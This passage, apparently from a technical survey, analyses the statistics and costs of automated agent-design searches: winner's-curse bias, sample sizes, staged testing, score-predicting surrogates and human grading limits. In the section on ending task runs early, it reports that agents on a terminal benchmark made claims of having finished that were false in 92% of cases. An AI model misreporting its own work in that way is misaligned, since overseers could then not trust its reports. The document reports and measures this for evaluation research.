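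When every candidate has the same number of runs, the correction lowers the estimate for the top candidate but doesn't change the ranking. Noise also makes the search choose worse candidates. The truly best of 80 candidates with τ = 3 is expected to be 2.43 × 3 = 7.3 points above the average. Choosing by noisy scores is expected to gain only a fraction τ / √(τ² + σ²) of this, here 0.43, or about 3.1 points. With 240 runs per candidate instead of 60, the fraction rises to 0.69 and the expected gain to 5.0 points, but evaluation costs four times as much.

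Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this kind of correction on Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed selection set. They also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used. With 16 questions in the selection set, the final version's score exceeded its accuracy on the unused questions by 13 to 20 points, depending on the task and the model. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

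To check the correction, they used separate runs in which every candidate had a score on the unused questions. With a selection set of 16, the winners' measured lead over their round's average was 5.0 points too high on average. The correction brought the average lead to within 0.6 points of the true value. The bell-curve version worked less well where a few rewrites had scored very badly, because those rewrites widened the spread of scores without making the ordinary candidates easier to tell apart.

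The correction works less well over a whole run. Candidates in a round share some error because they face the same questions and the loop compares each with the same current version. Reusing the selection set also lets errors carry over from round to round. When Hu and Tang applied the correction at every step, it removed most of the average overstatement, but the reported gain in individual settings still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. Scoring only the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and took a tenth of the search's evaluation budget, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

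Loops that keep any apparent improvement can also keep harmful edits, especially when most edits are harmful. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on the version they replaced. An edit that lowers true accuracy by one standard error still has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement, and when it does, the measured gain averages half a standard error.

Accepting only edits that brought a statistically significant improvement did not help in these experiments. On TREC, a question-sorting task, this rule reduced the final gain by 7 and 12 points because it also rejected edits that worked. Using more questions did help on TREC, where the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 questions to 24.2 with 256. On school mathematics, where no version of the loop gained much, the larger set made no clear difference. Hu and Tang searched over instructions,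 not agent code, and they expect agents whose runs vary more to show a larger winner's curse.

### From the search data to new questions

El and colleagues' experiments cover whole agent designs. They followed the setup of Meta Agent Search: GPT-4o wrote 30 agents per search, and the agents ran on GPT-3.5. The meta-agent worked from only the seven hand-made starting designs in the parallel setting, and from the seven best designs so far in the evolutionary setting. The agent with the highest search score was then tested on different questions. The table gives averages over three runs.

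| Benchmark | Parallel: search → test | Evolutionary: search → test | Best starting agent: test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 72.5 → 72.6 | 74.4 → 73.2 | 64.8 |
| Multilingual mathematics | 56.2 → 51.8 | 56.5 → 53.5 | 38.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 76.3 → 67.8 | 76.6 → 65.8 | 62.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 35.2 → 31.3 | 33.8 → 28.5 | 30.0 |

The MMLU agents lost 8.5 points in the parallel setting and 10.8 in the evolutionary one. Each search used 128 questions, which gives a standard error of about 4 points at 70% accuracy. If 30 equally good agents had independent errors, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average. The expected excess is smaller here because the agents all answered the same questions. So the winner's curse probably does not explain the whole drop in either setting.

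Differences between the task samples may explain part of the drop. The MMLU test used a different set of 200 questions, and two random samples of these sizes can easily differ in difficulty by several points. A third setting, in which the meta-agent saw every earlier design, also lost 8.5 points on MMLU, as expected if the test questions were harder. A large drop in the scores of agents that the search had not selected would be better evidence for this explanation. On reading comprehension, which used samples of the same sizes, the scores hardly fell, and the gain over the starting agents remained.

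For GPQA, the search used only 32 questions, each asked five times. The repeats reduced the noise from the model's sampling, but 160 answers to 32 questions are much less informative about other questions than answers to 160 different ones. In the evolutionary setting, the selected agent scored 28.5% on the test, below the 30.0% of the best agent in the starting library. With 160 test questions and a standard error of over 3 points, this difference is too small to show that the search made the agents worse. The test shows no improvement either, which a team could not have known from the search score of 33.8%.

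### Planning a comparison between two agents

To choose a number of runs, a team has to decide how small an improvement it wants to detect. The usual standard accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and asks for 80% power, which means that a real difference of the chosen size will show up in four experiments out of five. If two agents have success rates p₁ and p₂ and each attempts its own random tasks, the number of runs per agent is

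n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

In the formula, 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve for the 5% risk and the 80% power. For a rise from 40% to 45%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,530 runs per agent. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 385 runs per agent, because doubling the difference cuts the number to roughly a quarter. With 60 runs per agent, a real rise of five points would reach significance less than one time in ten.

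Pairing reduces these numbers. Both agents attempt the same tasks, and the analysis uses the difference on each task: +1 if only the new agent succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they get the same result. Tasks that are easy or hard for both agents then no longer add noise. If the agents get different results on a fraction q of the tasks and the true difference is Δ, the number of tasks needed is

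n = 7.85 × (q − Δ²) / Δ².

If two agents' results are unrelated, q is 49% in this example and pairing doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed. If they differ on 25% of the tasks, about 780 tasks are enough to detect the five-point rise, which is more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If they differ on 10%, about 310 are enough. Wang compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that pairing typically halves the variance when each model answers once, which corresponds to needing about 780 tasks here. Two designs around the same model may agree more often than two different models do, so pairing could reduce the number of tasks further in a search, but a large change to the workflow could cancel that advantage.

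A team that has no more tasks to add can run each one several times. In Wang's results, most of the noise left after pairing came from the models' sampling, and extra runs average this out. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a difference of 11 points to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

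Repeated runs cannot replace new tasks, however. Suppose that sampling accounts for four-fifths of the paired variance, roughly the minimum implied by Wang's results on the mathematics benchmark MATH500. Detecting the five-point rise would then take about 280 tasks and 1,400 runs per agent with five runs per task, compared with 780 tasks and 780 runs per agent with one run per task. Even with unlimited repeats, the comparison would need about 155 tasks. Repeated runs on 60 tasks can show which agent is better on those tasks, but they cannot reliably show that a five-point improvement extends to others.

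For SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, or 4,500 task runs. Detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs of the benchmark. These calculations also treat the 500 tasks as fixed.

### Ranking candidates with unequal numbers of runs

Some searches give promising candidates more runs than other candidates. Ranking by raw success rate is then unreliable, because a candidate with four successes in four attempts would rank above one with 45 in 60. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, which builds on the *Huxley-Gödel Machine* of Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), adds task runs one at a time and ranks candidates by a cautious estimate of their success rate.

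If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before testing, then after s successes and f failures the plausible rates follow the Beta distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). A candidate's rank depends on a low quantile of this distribution. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* uses the 5th percentile, which the true rate exceeds with 95% probability under these assumptions. For 45 successes in 60 runs, the 5th percentile is about 0.65. For s successes and no failures, it is 0.05^(1/(s + 1)), so four successes in four runs give 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.55. The candidate with 60 runs therefore ranks higher.

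The search uses the low quantile to select which candidate to return at the end. During the search, the system chooses what to test next by random draws from Beta distributions. A candidate with few runs has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is tested again.

The penalty for a short record shrinks quickly as runs are added. A candidate with seven successes in seven runs would have a 5th percentile of 0.69, enough to overtake the one with 45 in 60. This is because the calculation treats all success rates as equally plausible beforehand, although most candidates in a search are small edits of one another. If the candidates were known to average 40% with a τ of 3 points, the earlier correction would give estimates of about 41% for the candidate with seven successes and about 46% for the one with 45 in 60.

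The quantile also doesn't account for the number of candidates. In the example with 80 equal candidates and independent errors, the winner would have about 33 successes in 60. The 5th percentile for its success rate would be 0.44, still above the true rate of 0.40. Testing the winner on a fresh set of tasks would give an estimate without this selection bias, but it would take more runs and wouldn't remove the grader's systematic errors.

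## What the evaluations cost and how to cut the bill

A team can work out most of a search's bill before starting it. Let m be the number of candidates, n the number of tasks, k the number of repeats of each task, c the average price of one task run and g the price of writing one candidate. Then

total cost = m × (n × k × c + g).

The price c is mostly the model provider's charge for the text the agent sends and receives. It grows quickly with the length of the task, because an agent usually resends its whole history at every step. Writing a candidate usually costs less than evaluating it. In Meta Agent Search, the meta-agent that wrote the candidates ran on a stronger and more expensive model than they did, yet Hu and colleagues spent most of their money running the candidates.

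Elapsed time needs a separate estimate. All of a candidate's task runs can go on at once, but a candidate that builds on earlier results has to wait for them. If the search works on r candidates at a time, then

elapsed time ≈ (m / r) × (time to write a candidate + time to test it).

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 candidates on SWE-bench, two at a time, in about two weeks, or 40 rounds of a little over eight hours each. Running more tasks in parallel shortens a round without adding to the model bill, but a round can't be shorter than its longest task run. Producing more candidates per round also saves time, but the meta-agent then has fewer results from other candidates to use when it writes each one.

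### From cents to hundreds of dollars per task run

At 2024 prices, one Meta Agent Search cost about $500 on the ARC puzzles and about $300 on each question-answering benchmark. The ARC search scored 25 candidates five times on each of 20 validation puzzles, which took 2,500 task runs. Scoring them the same way on the 60 test puzzles added 7,500 runs, three-quarters of the total, to measure test performance that the search did not need. If the $500 covers all 10,000 runs, each cost about five cents.

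For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues estimate a cost of $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, or $5.83 per task run. Sixty Polyglot tasks cost only $5 because the exercises are shorter and the agents ran on the cheaper o3-mini. The full SWE-bench search cost about $22,000, while the variants without an archive or without self-editing cost about $10,000 each. Part of the difference is probably that better agents often do more work on each task. Zhang and colleagues report that their higher-scoring agents generally cost more to run, with some exceptions. A budget based on the starting agent's cost may therefore be too low for a successful search.

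Longer tasks cost much more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 computer terminal tasks, such as repairing a faulty analysis of climate data, with a three-hour limit on each. One pass through the benchmark cost from about $285 with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to about $30,581 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These estimates use list prices without the discounts that providers give for text a model has already processed, so an actual bill would probably be lower.

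| Evaluation | Model running the agent | Price per task run | Larger bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search, ARC | GPT-3.5 | about $0.05 | about $500 per search |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | o3-mini | $0.08 | $5 per 60 tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $5.83 | about $22,000 per search |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Hunyuan hy4 | $3.71 | about $285 per pass |
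| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $67.60 | about $5,205 per pass |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | $397.16 | about $30,581 per pass |

These prices make statistical precision expensive. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% takes about 1,530 runs per agent, as calculated earlier. At $5.83 per run, that costs about $8,900 for one candidate and $714,000 for 80. A search doesn't need that precision for every candidate, but even a rough score is expensive on long tasks. Testing 80 candidates once each on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 would cost about $23,000 with hy4 and $2.4 million with GPT-6 Astra. After one run of each of the 77 tasks, the score of an agent that solves half of them has a standard error of 5.7 points. Testing the candidates one after another, with all 77 tasks in parallel, could take up to ten days.

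### When a search pays for itself

A search is a one-time cost, but the agent it finds may answer queries for years. El and colleagues calculate how many queries the new agent must answer before its cost per correct answer, including the search, falls below the best hand-made agent's. Let C₀ be the cost of the search. The hand-made agent has accuracy a₀ and costs c₀ per query, and the new one has accuracy a₁ and costs c₁ per query.

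The old agent costs c₀/a₀ per correct answer. After n queries, the new agent has cost C₀ + nc₁ in total and has given na₁ correct answers. It is the cheaper of the two when

(C₀ + nc₁) / (na₁) < c₀/a₀,

which rearranges to

n > C₀ / (a₁c₀/a₀ − c₁).

The expression in brackets is the saving per query. Its first term is the cost of getting as many correct answers from the old agent as the new agent gives per query on average, and its second term is the new agent's cost per query. Suppose a $300 search raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, and both agents cost $0.05 per query. The saving is 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.5 − 0.05 = $0.01 per query, so the search pays for itself after 30,000 queries.

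If the new agent costs $0.055 per query, the break-even point doubles to 60,000 queries. At $0.06, there is no break-even point. In general, a break-even point exists only if the price per query rises by a smaller percentage than accuracy does. Designs that run the model five times and take a vote often fail this condition.

El and colleagues counted both writing and testing the agents towards C₀. The new agent broke even after about 15,000 examples on two of their four benchmarks, reading comprehension and general knowledge (MMLU), but only in the parallel setting, where the meta-agent ignored its earlier candidates. In every other combination of benchmark and setting, the new agent never became cheaper per correct answer.

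Based on the test accuracies given earlier, the parallel search raised accuracy on MMLU by a factor of only 1.08, so the new agent could pay off only if it cost less than 8% more per query than the old one. On multilingual mathematics, the factor was 1.35. If the break-even calculation used these accuracies, the lack of a break-even point means that the new agent cost at least 35% more per query.

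Cost per correct answer is a good measure when a team can check the answers cheaply and discard the wrong ones. El and colleagues note that their analysis suits tasks with strong verifiers. But many teams have a fixed number of queries and want as many of them as possible answered correctly. If each additional correct answer is worth v dollars to such a team, the search pays for itself when

n > C₀ / [v(a₁ − a₀) − (c₁ − c₀)].

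With v = $1, the $300 search in the example breaks even after 3,000 queries instead of 30,000. A more expensive agent can also be worthwhile if its extra correct answers are worth more than its extra cost.

An expensive search can also pay off sooner than a cheap one if the tasks are expensive. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench search cost $22,000 and raised the score from 20% to 50%. If the original and improved agents both cost $5.83 per task, the first formula gives a break-even point of about 2,500 repairs. If the improved agent costs twice as much per task, the break-even point rises to about 7,500. If it costs two and a half times as much, the search never pays for itself by this measure.

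The accuracy a₁ in these formulas should come from a final test set, not from the search. In the $300 example, if the measured 60% were partly luck and the new agent's true accuracy were 55%, the first formula would put the break-even point at 60,000 queries, twice the number the team had planned on.

### Testing in stages

The simplest way to save money is to stop testing poor candidates early. Zhang and colleagues first ran each candidate on ten SWE-bench tasks to check that it could still edit code. Candidates that passed went on to 50 more tasks. If a candidate then solved over 40% of the 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive, it attempted another 140.

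At a pass rate of 51% for the first stage, 80 candidates need

80 × 10 + 41 × 50 = 2,850 task runs

for the first two stages, instead of the 4,800 needed to test all of them on 60 tasks. At $5.83 per run, the bill falls from $28,000 to about $16,600. That leaves about $5,400 of the estimated $22,000 for writing the candidates and for the 140-task evaluations, which cost about $800 each.

This first stage loses little information because it removes only broken agents. Screening by score is riskier. In the Polyglot search, a candidate had to solve at least five of the first ten tasks (more than 40%) to reach the larger set. The best agent from that search solved 38% of its 50 tasks. If the ten tasks were a random sample, an agent with a true success rate of 38% would pass only about one time in three. The actual ten may have been easier than average, but a cutoff so close to the best agents'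 success rate will reject many good agents by chance.

Even so, a score-based screen can be worth the money. In the earlier example, the true quality of the 80 candidates averages 40%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Testing them all on 60 tasks takes 4,800 runs, and the chosen candidate is expected to be 3.1 points better than average. The same number of runs could instead test every candidate on 20 tasks and then the best 20 candidates on 160 new ones. The standard error in the first stage is 11 points, so the truly best candidate has about an even chance of reaching the second. But the second stage measures the remaining 20 much more accurately, and the expected gain rises to about 4.3 points. This calculation assumes that all 80 candidates exist before testing begins and that their errors are independent. If a search generates candidates one after another, the screen has to use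 a fixed cutoff score instead of selecting the best 20.

Staging can also bias the final scores, because a candidate may reach the last stage partly through luck in an earlier one. If luck added six points to its score on the first 60 tasks, that luck still adds 1.8 points to its combined score on 200 tasks. Using only the 140 new tasks for the final ranking removes this bias but raises the standard error from about 3.5 points to about 4.2.

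The choice of tasks for a cheap stage can also introduce a systematic error. Zhang and colleagues' 60 tasks all come from two projects, Django and the documentation tool Sphinx, even though they were based on a small subset designed to represent SWE-bench Verified. A candidate that improves mainly on other kinds of software, such as the astronomy package Astropy, might never reach the stage that includes such software.

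### Pooling the results of related candidates

The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* of Wang, Piękos and colleagues divides testing into smaller steps. It separates the decision to write a new candidate from the decision to test an existing one, and it assigns task runs one at a time, so a candidate that keeps failing uses little of the budget.

Its other saving comes from how it chooses parents. A search that picks a parent wants one whose descendants will be good, and an agent's own score is an imperfect guide to that, as the low-scoring ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent showed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. If the clade has s successes and f failures in total, the agent's estimated value as a parent is

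s / (s + f).

Suppose an agent has solved four of ten tasks and its three children have solved six, seven and six of ten. The agent's own success rate is 40%, with a standard error of about 15 points. The pooled rate for all four agents is 23 out of 40, or 57.5%, with a standard error of about 8 points. The extra precision adds no cost because the search has already run the children on their tasks.

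However, the pooled rate measures the whole family and can be misleading about any one member. A good agent with three broken children would get a low value, although the children may have failed only because the meta-agent chose three bad edits. A new agent without children has no pooled data to add to its own few runs. The search therefore uses each candidate's own record to choose which agent to return at the end. Wang, Piękos and colleagues report that their method found better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine on both SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot while using fewer hours of computation. Because the method changes both how parents are chosen and how task runs are allocated, this result does not show how much the pooling contributed.

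### Predicting a score instead of measuring it

*AgentSquare* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a surrogate to search over agents made of interchangeable parts. It splits 16 published agents into modules for planning, reasoning, tool use and memory, which can be combined in 1,050 ways.

AgentSquare alternates between two operations. In the first, a model writes new modules, and the program tests the resulting agents on real tasks. In the second, a model proposes new combinations of existing modules. A language model then reads descriptions of the modules and the scores of earlier agents, and predicts a score for each combination. The next round starts from the combination with the highest predicted score. Shang and colleagues don't use the predictor for agents with newly written modules, because there are no earlier results to base a prediction on.

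A prediction costs far less than a full evaluation. In ALFWorld, one of the test environments, an agent carries out household tasks by typing commands. Evaluating a simple agent there with GPT-4o cost about $60, while a prediction cost about 1.5 cents, or 0.025% as much. A whole search with GPT-4o cost between $189 and $469, depending on the benchmark. The ALFWorld search averaged $14 per iteration, well below the $60 for one full evaluation, which suggests that it tested agents on only part of the benchmark.

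Shang and colleagues show the predictor's accuracy only in plots, where predicted and measured scores lie close together. The agents in the main plots are random combinations of existing modules. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) report numbers in *AgentSwift*. They tested 220 agent designs and used about 176 to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to predict scores, about 22 for validation and another 22 for the final test. The table compares two versions of their predictor, built on different models, with GPT-4o on a scale where a perfect agent scores 100 points.

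| Predictor | Average error (points) | Rank correlation with measured scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, based on Mistral | 5.3 | 0.90 |
| Trained model, based on Qwen | 5.5 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o, shown examples of tested agents | 8.9 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 20.7 | 0.06 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the predictor puts all agents in the right order, and 0 means its order is no better than chance. Without earlier results to learn from, GPT-4o could hardly tell good designs from bad ones. The test set had only about 22 agents, so the correlation of 0.90 is uncertain, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.77 to 0.96.

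The high correlation also depends on how different the tested agents were. The reported errors imply that the measured scores in the test set had a standard deviation of about 18 points, some of which probably comes from differences between benchmarks. The trained predictor's errors had a standard deviation of 7.7 points, which makes a single prediction about as accurate as 42 real task runs of an agent that succeeds half the time. A surrogate this accurate can discard poor designs, but it can't rank the good ones. If the scores of the candidates in a search have a standard deviation of only 3 points, then by the formula from the previous section, only 13% of the variation in predicted scores would reflect real differences.

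The surrogate's errors also differ from those of a short test. Running more tasks averages out bad luck, but a surrogate that overrates designs with elaborate memory modules will do so every time. A search that relied only on its predictions would fill up with such designs. A model that reviews an agent's output instead of its design is another cheap signal with this weakness.

AgentSwift guards against the problem by running one new agent on the real tasks in each round. To choose that agent, it starts from a parent design, generates a small batch of recombined designs and keeps the one with the best predicted score. It builds on that design with a batch containing newly written parts, then with a batch of small corrections based on failures, each time keeping the design with the best prediction. After the real test, the gap between the final design's predicted and measured scores influences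 the choice of the next parent, so the search also looks at designs where the predictor was wrong.

This procedure is a form of tree search, in which each design is a branch and the program decides which branch to extend. Tree search can lead to better agents after the same number of tests, but it doesn't lower the price of a test or the number of tests per round. The surrogate reduces the share of designs that need a test. Both require a model to write more designs, so g rises while the testing bill falls. This is worthwhile when a test costs $60, but not when it costs a few cents.

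In the AgentSwift experiments, each search method could evaluate at most 60 agents. On ALFWorld, AgentSwift's best agent scored 80.6%, compared with 70.1% for AgentSquare and 56.7% for Meta Agent Search. When Li and colleagues replaced the surrogate with full evaluation of every design, the search progressed more slowly because evaluating poor agents used up much of the budget.

The limit of 60 does not appear to include the 220 tests that produced the surrogate's training data. If those tests were spread evenly over the seven benchmarks, they would add about 31 evaluations to each search, an increase of about half. Li and colleagues also used 30 tested agents to adapt the surrogate to a benchmark outside its training data. For a single search, these extra tests may cost more than the surrogate saves, but a team that searches repeatedly on similar tasks can reuse the surrogate.

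The choice of parts may matter as much as the surrogate. In AgentSquare's experiments with GPT-4o, random combinations of published modules beat Meta Agent Search on four of six benchmarks with the same token budget. On ALFWorld, the random combinations scored 62.0% and Meta Agent Search scored 54.3%. Limiting the search to parts that people have already found useful means fewer evaluations of bad designs, but it also excludes designs that need an entirely different structure. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a search over all possible code might find more sophisticated agents with more iterations.

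### Ending task runs early

An agent that acts in an environment, such as a simulated house or a real terminal, may take hundreds of steps on one task. Two further methods make such agents cheaper to evaluate. A validity filter checks, before the expensive run, that the candidate starts without crashing and issues only commands that the environment accepts. The filter costs almost nothing and, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's first stage, mainly removes agents that would have failed anyway. A short rollout stops each run before the agent has finished and uses the progress so far as the score.

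Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives a good idea of what short rollouts save and miss, because its grader checked each run every 30 minutes. The first hour accounted for 18% of the spending and 58% of the solved tasks, while the third accounted for 51% and 21%. A task solved in the third hour therefore cost about $708, compared with $90 in the first, although discounts for repeated text would narrow that gap.

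Stopping after one hour would therefore save about four-fifths of the money, but it would also change the ranking. GPT-6 Astra solved 34 of its 36 tasks within the hour by this count and would stay on top. Hunyuan hy4 would fall from fourth place to ninth and DeepSeek V4 Pro from eighth to 13th, because they solved many of their tasks late. These results compare models rather than agent designs, but the same could happen in a search over designs. A design that spends its first hour reading and planning would look worse in a one-hour test than one that starts editing at once.

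Part of this error comes from measuring the limit in hours. Hunyuan hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 68, but each step took over two minutes. A limit on steps or spending would be fairer to slow models and would keep provider delays from affecting a candidate's score.

Stopping only the runs that are going to fail would be better still, since between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra used an average of $664 on an unsolved task and $101 on a solved one. But those runs are hard to recognise in advance. The agents' own reports are no help, as 92% of their claims to have finished came in runs that never passed. Runs with long streaks of repeated commands tended to score lower, so a program could watch for those. However, among the runs that used the full three hours and still failed, Li and colleagues could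 not reliably tell from such statistics which had made more progress.

Partial credit makes unfinished runs more informative, because two designs that both fail a task can still get different scores. On 30 of the tasks, the agent had to reproduce the behaviour of an existing scientific or engineering program. The average score was 0.22 when only complete success counted and 0.65 when the grader also credited intermediate stages. For a given average score, the variance with partial credit is also no higher than with pass-or-fail grading, so fewer runs may be enough. Partial credit helps only if the intermediate stages lead to the finished task. Otherwise the search may choose designs that do well on the early stages and never finish.

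### Searching with a cheaper model

The largest savings can come from running the candidates on a cheap model during the search, then moving the winner to a better one. Hu and colleagues searched on ARC with GPT-3.5, then tried the three best agents on other models. The table shows the agents' accuracy, in per cent, on the 60 test puzzles.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
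|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-made agent for each model | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| First in the search | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Second in the search | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Third in the search | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

All three discovered agents beat the hand-made ones on GPT-4, so the search had found something useful beyond GPT-3.5. But their order on GPT-3.5 was reversed on every other model. With Claude Sonnet, a team that had kept only the first agent would have gained nothing over the best hand-made design, while the third was nine points better. The three were within about a point of each other on GPT-3.5, too close to rank with 60 puzzles, so part of the reversal may be chance. Hu and colleagues also suggest that the order changed because GPT-3.5, which was poor at judging and correcting its answers, needed an elaborate feedback procedure, whereas the stronger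 models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of correction.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results also vary with the model. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the SWE-bench search, which had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran it on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, it scored 33.0%, compared with 23.0%. But the Polyglot agent kept hardly any of its advantage when moved from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

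It is therefore safer to test several finalists on the expensive model than to test only the winner. At the prices of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, a search that tested 80 candidates once each with hy4 and then three finalists once each with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $115,000, including about $92,000 for the finalists. Using Astra throughout would cost $2.4 million. With only 77 tasks, a single pass would leave a standard error of several points on each finalist's score, so the team might have to pay for more Astra runs to choose between them.

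## How human review limits the search

Cheaper models and shorter tests reduce the price of task runs, but they hardly help when only a person can grade the outputs. Suppose a search produces 80 candidates, each candidate completes 60 tasks, and an expert needs ten minutes to grade one output. The grading takes

80 × 60 × 10 minutes = 800 hours,

which is 20 weeks of full-time work for one person. At $90 an hour it would cost $72,000, more than three times the estimated cost of the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench search.

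### Throughput and delay

Hiring more reviewers raises throughput, the number of outputs graded per week. Ten people could grade all 4,800 outputs in two weeks if the outputs were all ready at the start. But a search that builds on earlier results produces its outputs in stages, so its duration also depends on delay, the time between finishing a candidate and receiving its score.

Suppose the search makes one candidate at a time. Writing and running it takes 1 hour, and one reviewer takes 10 hours to grade its 60 outputs, so a cycle lasts 11 hours. Writing and running candidates ten times faster would shorten the cycle to 10.1 hours, a saving of 8%. Even if those steps took no time, the saving would be only 9%. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one stage can never save more than that stage's share of the total time.

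If ten reviewers split each candidate's outputs, grading would take 1 hour and the full cycle 2 hours. All 80 cycles would then take 160 hours, or four working weeks. But the reviewers would be idle while the machine ran, so the team would pay for 1,600 hours to get 800 hours of grading. Adding more reviewers would save less and less time, since grading can't take less than the ten minutes needed for one output.

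A team could keep its reviewers busy by running several searches at once, but candidates would then have to queue. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and widely varying grading times, the average delay is

h / (1 − u),

where h is the average grading time and u is the share of the reviewer's time that is in use. With h at 10 hours, the delay is 20 hours for a reviewer who is busy half the time and 100 hours for one who is busy 90% of the time. High throughput and short delays therefore conflict unless the team pays for some idle time.

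### When people supply the fitness score

Researchers in evolutionary computing faced this problem decades ago. In interactive evolutionary computation, a person judges the candidates in place of a fitness function. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveys about 250 papers on the method. It began with a 1986 program by the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which the user picked among insect-like drawings and the program mutated the chosen one. Later systems used the method to compose melodies, fit hearing aids and light computer-generated scenes.

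Takagi calls human fatigue the field's biggest remaining problem. Fatigue usually limits a search to 10 or 20 generations, and each generation can include only as many candidates as fit on a screen or, for sounds, as the user can remember. One drawing program showed 20 images at a time, so 20 generations meant judging 400 images. The worked case needs 4,800 judgements of ten minutes each.

Some remedies made each judgement easier. Rating on five or seven levels instead of 100 significantly reduced fatigue in user tests. In simulations, the lost precision mattered only after tens or hundreds of generations, which people never reach. Other systems tried to predict the user's scores, and one showed the user only the ten candidates with the highest predicted scores out of 200. Such predictions are difficult because people judge candidates relative to others in the same generation, so the same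 rating can mean different things early and late in a search.

Takagi also explains that short searches are often enough because a user who can't tell two pictures apart can accept either, so the search only has to reach a region of good pictures. This is less reassuring for agent designs, because a five-point difference in success rate may matter a great deal to a team, but nobody can see it by looking at a few outputs.

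Newer studies suggest that fatigue is milder. In *Evolving machine learning workflows through interactive AutoML* (2024), 65% of participants ran all 35 available generations and fatigue did not seem to be a pressing factor, but participants interacted with the search at most ten times. Participants in *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures* (2024) spent less time on each evaluation as the session went on. On a scale from 1 to 8, they gave 5.13 to the statement that they had paid more attention at the beginning and 3.44 to the statement that the session took too long. Either tiredness or practice could explain the shorter evaluations. *InterEvo-TR* (2024), a study of people rating the readability of software tests, also reports that participants paid more attention at the start, and notes that its data cannot isolate fatigue.

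### Fallible reviewers

Powers, Pell and Bongard (2020), in *A Framework for Search and Application Agnostic Interactive Optimization*, tested how much wrong answers harm a search. They ran 13 search methods on 24 mathematical functions, first giving each method the function's true value and then a score based only on answers to the question "is this candidate better than that one?" A simulated participant gave the answers, with an accuracy the researchers set between 50% (chance) and 100%. The program compared each new candidate with earlier ones, moving down a branching tree until it found an empty place, which determined the candidate's score. The researchers repeated each search 120 times, with 5,000 candidates each time.

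Nearly every combination of method and function did at least as well with perfectly accurate comparisons as with the true values. The exceptions all involved one method, which did worse on 12 of the 24 functions. When the comparisons were 95% accurate, 34% of the combinations did significantly worse than with the true values, and only two did better.

The tree probably explains much of this sharp drop. In a balanced tree of 5,000 candidates, placing a new one takes about 12 comparisons. At 95% accuracy, the chance of getting all 12 right is 0.95¹², or 54%. One wrong answer near the top puts the candidate in the wrong half of the tree, and later correct answers can't correct the error.

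The experiment therefore shows that a search method can be fragile when its grader makes occasional random errors. No people took part, so it does not show how well real reviewers would do. The simulated participants were as likely to err on an obvious comparison as on a close one, whereas Powers and colleagues expect people to err less when the difference is large. About half the combinations also did significantly better with purely random answers than with the true values, which is hard to interpret. Takagi, however, cites simulations based on measured fluctuations in people's ratings, in which the noise had little effect on the search.

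Human reviewers can disagree often. In the METR study described earlier, maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their own projects had already merged. Some of those rejections may reflect changed standards or missing context, but a search that used such verdicts to score designs would still have noisy scores.

The cost of this noise can be calculated. Suppose a reviewer gives the wrong pass-or-fail verdict with probability ε, whichever design produced the output. A design with true success rate p then has an expected measured rate of

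p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

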